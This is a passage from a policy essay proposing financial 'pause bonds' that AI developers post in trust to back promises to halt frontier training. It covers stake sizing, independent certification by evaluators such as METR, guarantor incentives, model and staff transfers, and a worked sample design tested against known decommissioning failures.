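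Filling the trust by instalments would not work. Reactor owners can pay in over decades because they know roughly when the plant will close, but an AI developer might meet its pause condition a few months after signing. A developer that spends $50 billion a year on computing and pays 5 percent of that into the trust would need ten years to reach $25 billion. The developer should therefore post the whole stake at the start and add to it only as the company grows.

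Computing spending is probably a better guide to that growth than revenue, because a developer pays for the computers before the new model earns anything. But a contribution based on spending could miss new designs that reach dangerous capabilities at a smaller scale. Friedman (2025), in *Shared Residual Liability for Frontier AI Firms*, warns of the same problem with safety rules based on a fixed model size.

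As the trustee returns part of the stake during the pause, the developer could use the money for wages and computing leases. It would owe these bills whether it paused or not, but a pause delays the sales that would normally pay them. If the bills come to $1.5 billion a month and the cost of pausing falls evenly over the year, the figures in billions of dollars would be:

| Months completed | Cost of finishing the pause | Stake still needed | Released so far | Bills so far |
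|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20 | 25 | 0 | 0 |
| 3 | 15 | 18.75 | 6.25 | 4.5 |
| 6 | 10 | 12.5 | 12.5 | 9 |
| 9 | 5 | 6.25 | 18.75 | 13.5 |
| 12 | 0 | 0 | 25 | 18 |

The releases cover the bills, but the first release comes only after a month, so the developer would need about $1.5 billion of other cash until then.

This schedule fails if the temptation to break the pause grows towards the end, for example because a rival is about to catch up. If $12 billion of the $20 billion cost falls in the last three months, the trustee must still hold $15 billion of the $25 billion after nine months, so it could have released only $10 billion towards bills of $13.5 billion. A separate cash account for bills, on top of the $25 billion, would avoid this conflict but tie up more money.

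A ban on using the trust's money for other purposes is also harder to enforce than with a reactor trust. An invoice for computing looks the same whether the computers serve customers or train a secret model. The trustee should therefore pay cloud providers directly, and only for computers that an inspector has confirmed are not training a new model. The developer could still use those computers to run its existing models and earn back some of the lost revenue.

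The trustee could also hold the leases on the developer's largest groups of training computers, so that the developer would need the trustee's agreement to restart. This would be a weak form of what Patell and Guest call a "foreclosure guarantee", a step that makes breaking a promise difficult or impossible rather than just expensive. It would be weak because the developer might own other data centres or rent computers through another company.

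### Who certifies that a pause has begun, held and ended

Certifying a pause is harder than inspecting a plugged well, because the certifier has to know what the developer's computers and staff are doing. They would probably have to work inside the company to find out.

Amodei proposed something like this in September 2026, in a passage quoted in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (Gyges, 2026). Each leading developer would give a team of outside evaluators ongoing access similar to an employee's. Amodei called this "the key step for verifiability of any pacing commitments" and compared the evaluators to the supervisors that regulators place inside banks.

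METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, is the closest thing to such a certifier today. For its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), four competing developers (Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI) took part in a pilot study of the risks from AI agents used inside the companies. In a progress report that June, METR (2026) argued that repeating such company-wide assessments periodically is a much more promising way to assess misalignment than examining one model when it is released. A pause bond would need the same approach, since a developer could break its promise with a model it never releases.

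METR's October 2026 review of an Anthropic risk report illustrates how far outsiders can judge a developer's claims. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) assessed Anthropic's claim that, as of July, its models posed a low risk of catastrophic harm through misalignment. Their best guess was that the claim was right, mainly because the models' capabilities were limited rather than because of Anthropic's safeguards or training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk.

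The reviewers had only Anthropic's internal report to work from. The company could veto or redact the review, but it redacted nothing, and Jurkovic and colleagues did not change their conclusions. With this kind of access, outsiders can tell whether a company's argument is weak but can't check most of the facts behind it, so their review wouldn't be enough to decide who keeps $25 billion.

METR's access has since improved. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced in mid-October that a METR team had begun to receive employee-like access. On November 5, the team published its findings on how much AI was speeding up the company's research. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence the evaluators had found most informative, to avoid helping other developers. METR was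 free to report the redactions and to publish its main conclusions about risk.

Redaction might be less of a problem for a bond than for the public. A certifier could give the trustee a verdict without publishing the evidence, and if the developer appealed, an arbitrator bound to secrecy could see all of it. But more access doesn't settle every question. METR wrote that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that even Anthropic's own researchers were very uncertain about it.

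This uncertainty would cause the most trouble at thresholds. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's July models was low, but considered it "plausible" that the models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. Suppose that crossing this threshold triggered a pause. The pause would begin if the developer had to rule out a crossing, but not if the certifier had to prove one.

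Making the developer rule it out is better, because a developer that disagrees can pause while it appeals. If the developer wins after two weeks, it has lost about $770 million at the rate in the example but kept its stake. This rule would cause some unnecessary pauses, and a developer would probably want a fast appeal before agreeing to it.

It should be easier to certify that a pause is holding. Evaluators can compare the developer's records of training runs with its cloud bills and the electricity its data centres use. But the bond's terms have to define exactly what must stop. OpenAI said in August 2026 that it would slow its model development, according to X-Risk Daily's *X-Risk Weekly* (2026). A certifier would struggle to determine when a slowdown like that had begun or ended, but could certify that no training run had used more than a stated amount of computing since a given date.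 A fixed end date would also avoid a dispute over whether the developer had become safe enough to resume.

Gyges argues that METR can't be a meaningful check on Anthropic because it has too few staff, close social ties to AI companies, and no authority that Anthropic can't revoke. The last objection is the most serious for a bond but the easiest to fix. The bond's terms could bar Anthropic from revoking METR's access until the commitment ends and treat any attempt to do so as a breach.

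The social ties are harder to address. Anthropic says that evaluators shouldn't own shares in the company they evaluate, but Gyges points out that rules for financial auditors also cover personal relationships. METR has been willing to criticise Anthropic. Its May review (METR 2026) found that the company's February report did not adequately support its conclusion about the risk from automated research. But no review so far has been one on which billions of dollars depended. A regulator should choose the certifier for a bond, and the trust should pay the certifier's fees, so that the developer can't replace a strict certifier.

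### Guarantors that would lose money from a pause

A parent company that guarantees a reactor's decommissioning has no reason to want the work left undone, since it would then have to pay. But a cloud provider or investor that guarantees an AI developer's pause may well want the developer to break its promise, because the provider rents computers to the developer, the investor owns its shares, and both could lose money from a pause.

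*Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reprints AI safety advocate Nathan Calvin's list of complaints about Anthropic, which includes deals for $500 billion of computing. Amodei replied that such deals are ordinary business. They probably are, but the companies on the other side would be awkward guarantors of a pause.

Suppose a cloud provider guarantees the whole $25 billion stake and would lose $5 billion of profit if the developer paused. What it wants depends on whether it can recover its loss from the developer, as a surety normally can:

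| Who finally pays after a breach | Developer's expected penalty | Provider's expected gain or loss from a breach |
|---|---|---|
| Developer repays the full $25 billion | $20 billion | Gains $5 billion |
| Provider bears the full $25 billion | Nothing | Loses $15 billion |
| Developer pays $25 billion and provider loses a further $7 billion | $20 billion | Loses $0.6 billion |

If the developer repays the provider in full after a breach, the provider would prefer that the developer break its promise to pause. If the provider can't recover anything from the developer, it has a strong reason to enforce the pause, but the developer is risking someone else's money. Both have a reason to keep the promise only if each would lose more than it would gain from a breach. The provider would charge for taking on the extra $7 billion of risk.

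A cloud provider could be worth the fee because, besides paying, it knows roughly how many computers the developer is using and can switch them off. An investor has no such power and may gain more from a breach. If a breach added $200 billion to the developer's value, an investor with a 10 percent holding would gain $20 billion, and would need to have $25 billion of its own at risk before it preferred a pause.

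An insurer has less to gain from a breach, provided it doesn't also hold many AI shares. But insurance weakens the customer's incentive to be careful, and Trout notes that this effect generally grows with the amount of cover. Making the customer bear part of each loss can counter this, but to deter a deliberate breach, the developer should bear nearly all of it. An insurer should therefore act as a surety, paying quickly and then recovering the money from the developer.

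Trout would also bar AI developers from relying on "pure captives", insurers owned by the company they insure. A pause bond needs the same ban because a captive, like a reactor owner that guarantees itself, adds no money from outside the company.

Rival developers are a less obvious choice of guarantor, but they have a reason to watch each other because they usually lose business if one of them breaks a pause. In Friedman's version of shared residual liability, each rival would contribute according to how risky it is and might recover the money later. If rivals guaranteed a pause bond, the trustee should take the stake of the developer that broke the pause before drawing on the rivals' money.

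Rivals could also misuse this role by falsely accusing a developer of crossing a threshold in order to win customers, so they should be able to submit evidence but not decide the case. Agreements between competitors to stop work could break antitrust law. Friedman thinks genuine safety agreements would probably survive a challenge but suggests an explicit exemption to remove the doubt.

Most of these guarantors would weaken together if AI shares fell, much as offshore guarantors do when oil prices fall. The pause itself could cause the fall if investors took it as a sign that AI was more dangerous or less profitable than they had thought. The guarantees would then be weakest when the developer had to keep its promise.

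Adapting the NRC's net-worth test for guarantors could partly fix this problem. For a $25 billion pause bond, a similar test would require a guarantor to have a net worth of six times that amount, or $150 billion, without counting data centres, AI shares or money owed by AI developers. Few companies would pass, so several large banks could each issue a letter of credit instead, with a limit on how much each bank lends to the AI industry.

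### A stake that grows with the developer

Under BOEM's reserves test, an owner may have to post security when its oil field loses value. Under a pause bond, a developer's stake should instead rise with the company's value, because the developer has the most to gain from breaking its promise when its models are most valuable.

Suppose a developer is worth $500 billion when it signs, and a one-year pause would always cost it 4 percent of its value. With an 80 percent chance of forfeiture, it needs to stake 5 percent. The company then grows quickly (all figures in billions of dollars):

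| Time since signing | Company's value | Cost of pausing | Expected penalty with the original $25 billion stake | Stake needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| At signing | 500 | 20 | 20 | 25 |
| 1 year | 800 | 32 | 20 | 40 |
| 2 years | 1,250 | 50 | 20 | 62.5 |
| 3 years | 2,000 | 80 | 20 | 100 |

On the day the developer signs, the original stake is just large enough for the expected penalty to match the cost of pausing. Three years later, the developer would be $60 billion better off breaking its promise. Patell and Guest raised the same problem for governments. If the developer instead tops up its stake to 5 percent every year, the expected penalty matches the cost of pausing at each date.

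But a developer that already plans to break its promise has no reason to add another $37.5 billion in the third year. The bond should therefore treat a missed payment as a breach in itself. A missed payment would be much easier to prove than secret training, since the trustee only has to check whether the money arrived by the due date.

The developer could avoid most top-ups by staking its own shares. If it issued new shares to the trustee amounting to 5 percent of the company, they would be worth $25 billion at signing and $100 billion three years later. They would cost the existing owners almost nothing unless the developer forfeited them. The developer would have to issue more to the trustee only if it sold new shares to other investors.

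The NRC bars many reactor owners' trusts from buying the owner's securities, which makes sense for a fund that must pay for work after the owner gets into financial trouble. In a pause bond, the AI company's own shares serve mainly as a penalty, and they are worth most when the company is most tempted to break its promise. The money for wages and leases should still be in cash or Treasury bills, because the share price might fall during a pause.

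Anthropic has already given away shares on this scale. According to Mowshowitz, Amodei mentioned in his reply to Calvin a recent 5 percent stock contribution to a public benefit fund, which would be about $87.5 billion at the company's value after its first day of trading. A gift doesn't deter a company from breaking a promise, because keeping the promise wouldn't get the shares back. But the contribution suggests that a large developer could put up a stake of this size.

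Share prices can also be slow to reflect what a developer has. The offshore test values reserves at their average price over 12 months. If the developer in the table grew steadily from $1,250 billion to $2,000 billion over its third year, its average value that year would be $1,625 billion. Using that average would put its stake at about $81 billion, which is $19 billion too low. A bond that relies on valuations should use the latest price or the average, whichever is higher.

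Even the latest share price won't reflect a powerful model that investors don't know about. This may matter more as development speeds up. Anthropic was developing its AI systems twice as quickly as a year earlier, according to ABC News' *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, group says* (2026). The stake should therefore also rise when the certifier finds that an unreleased model is far more capable than anything on the market. The developer could give the trustee the extra shares at signing, to be put at risk only after such a finding, so that it can't refuse to hand them over later.

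### When the company, its models or its staff move

The seller of an offshore lease remains liable for the platforms it built. A similar rule would work fairly well for the sale of an AI company's assets. Suppose a developer is three months into a year-long pause and sells its models and data centres to a company that never agreed to pause. If the buyer starts training, the pause has failed even though the seller has done no training itself.

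The seller should therefore leave its stake in the trust until the pause ends, and lose it if the buyer uses the models or computers to resume training. The seller would then have a good reason to make the buyer take on the promise and provide security, as Apache did when it sold to Fieldwood. To match the offshore rule, the seller shouldn't be liable for a model the buyer developed separately.

If someone buys the developer's shares instead, the promise and the trust stay with the company. But the old shareholders can leave with their money, and the new ones may care less about the promise. This is another reason to put the stake in a trust beforehand rather than rely on a company's reputation.

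Transfers of model weights, the numbers that store what a model has learned, are harder to control than transfers of platforms. A platform can have only one operator at a time, but a developer can give the same weights to ten companies and keep a copy, and anyone with a copy and enough computers can train the model further. The former-owner rule can still work if the developer knows every recipient. Each recipient takes on the promise to pause and posts a stake, and the developer loses its own stake if any of them resumes training.

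Former-owner liability doesn't work once a developer publishes a model's weights, because anyone can download them without BOEM-style approval or even giving a name. The developer can't demand security from people it can't identify, and it can't make them stop using the weights or return their copies. A regulator can't find them all and order them to pay either. Holding the publisher liable for everything downloaders do would probably stop companies from publishing models, without giving the publisher any control over models it had already published.

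The bond could still treat publishing a model during a pause as a breach, which would deter a developer from evading its promise by letting others continue the work. It could also keep securing the developer's promise about its own future training. But once a model is public, no payment from the developer can make other people pause.

Staff pose a different problem because the developer doesn't own them. If 50 researchers leave a paused developer and start a new company, they take much of what they know with them. Making the old employer pay for what they do next would punish it for something it can't legally prevent, and would encourage it to make leaving difficult. A better rule would resemble Australia's, which also covers related companies. The developer would lose its stake if it or its controlling shareholders had funded the new company or supplied it with model weights or computers.

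If the researchers left on their own, their new company should need its own bond once it spends more than a set amount on computing. Otherwise a pause at one developer could move the work to another.

### One possible design

Put together, the parts that seem to work would make a bond like this for the developer worth $500 billion:

1. The developer promises to stop training runs above a stated amount of computing for 12 months if the certifier finds that a model may have crossed a named threshold and the developer can't rule it out.
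2. A regulator appoints the certifier, and the trust pays its fees. The developer loses its stake if it withdraws the certifier's access.
3. At signing, the developer issues new shares equal to 10 percent of the company to an outside trustee. Half are at risk immediately. The other half are also at risk once the certifier finds an unreleased model far more capable than anything on the market.
4. The developer also puts $9 billion in cash and Treasury bills into the trust, enough for six months of wages and computing leases. A letter of credit from a bank with little AI business covers any amount it hasn't yet paid in.
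5. The developer's main cloud providers agree to stop its large training runs when the certifier tells them to. A provider that doesn't must pay more than it could earn from the breach, and can't recover the money from the developer.
6. A company that buys or licenses the developer's models has to take on the promise and post its own stake. Publishing their weights during a pause counts as a breach.
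7. During a pause, the trustee pays the bills from the cash account every month. In the second half of the year it returns shares as the remaining cost falls, and the developer can sell them to pay later bills.
8. If the certifier finds a breach, the trustee immediately freezes the stake. The developer can appeal, but it gets nothing back unless it wins. Otherwise the trustee sells the shares and sends all the money to the Treasury.

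The trustee sells the shares because a government that kept them would profit from the training it was supposed to prevent. Neither the regulator nor the certifier receives any of the money, which gives them less reason to find a breach where there was none.

US courts generally refuse to enforce a contract term that sets a penalty for a breach rather than an estimate of the loss, so Congress might have to authorise the forfeiture. The trust must also prevent the developer and the regulator from agreeing to cancel the promise once keeping it becomes expensive.

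### Testing the design on three decommissioning failures

The NRC's minimum funding for a reactor can be far below a detailed estimate of the decommissioning cost, and a pause bond could also be set too low. Suppose a year's pause would actually cost the developer $40 billion rather than $20 billion. Not counting the cash, which runs down during the pause, putting the first half of the shares at risk creates an expected penalty of only $20 billion. Putting the other half at risk too would make the penalty just large enough. If the pause cost $60 billion, the developer would break its promise even with all the shares at stake.

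The cloud providers would then matter more than the money, because they could stop the training however much the developer had to gain. This would work on a developer that rents nearly all its computers, but one that owns its data centres would instead need on-site inspectors and a much larger stake.

The design protects better against a regulator that quietly waives its demands. BOEM excused companies from posting tens of billions of dollars in security, and changes of administration and lawsuits hindered its attempts to require more. Under this design, the trustee holds the shares from the day the developer signs, so the regulator never has to demand them. To waive the security, the regulator would have to ask openly for the shares to be returned to the developer, and the trust could require a court's approval.

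That wouldn't stop a government that publicly wanted the developer to continue. Congress could change the law, and voters might not object. Patell and Guest doubt that Americans would want to punish their leaders for breaking a promise to foreign adversaries if the country seemed to benefit. If the pause were part of an international agreement, the other countries could demand a say before anyone returned the stake, but they couldn't force the United States to honour the agreement.

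The danger of a default before the fund is full depends on how the developer pays. If it paid in instalments of 5 percent of its computing spending, the trust would hold only $3.75 billion after 18 months, and breaking its promise would cost the developer $3 billion on average. In this design, the shares are in place from the start and the letter of credit covers any missing cash, so the full stake would be in place even if the pause came early.

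The shares offer little protection if the developer is close to bankruptcy. If its value fell from $500 billion to $20 billion, the full 10 percent would be worth only $2 billion. The developer might then restart training in a last attempt to attract investors, and the cash and the letter of credit would be most of what it had to lose.

A bankrupt developer's creditors would also want to sell its models to the highest bidder, whether or not the bidder intended to pause. A law modelled on Canada's *Redwater* ruling could make the pause bind the bankrupt company's estate, so that the models could go only to a buyer that took on the promise and posted its own stake. The creditors would probably get less for the models, so lenders would have the same reason to check a developer's pause commitment as Alberta's banks have to check a producer's old wells.
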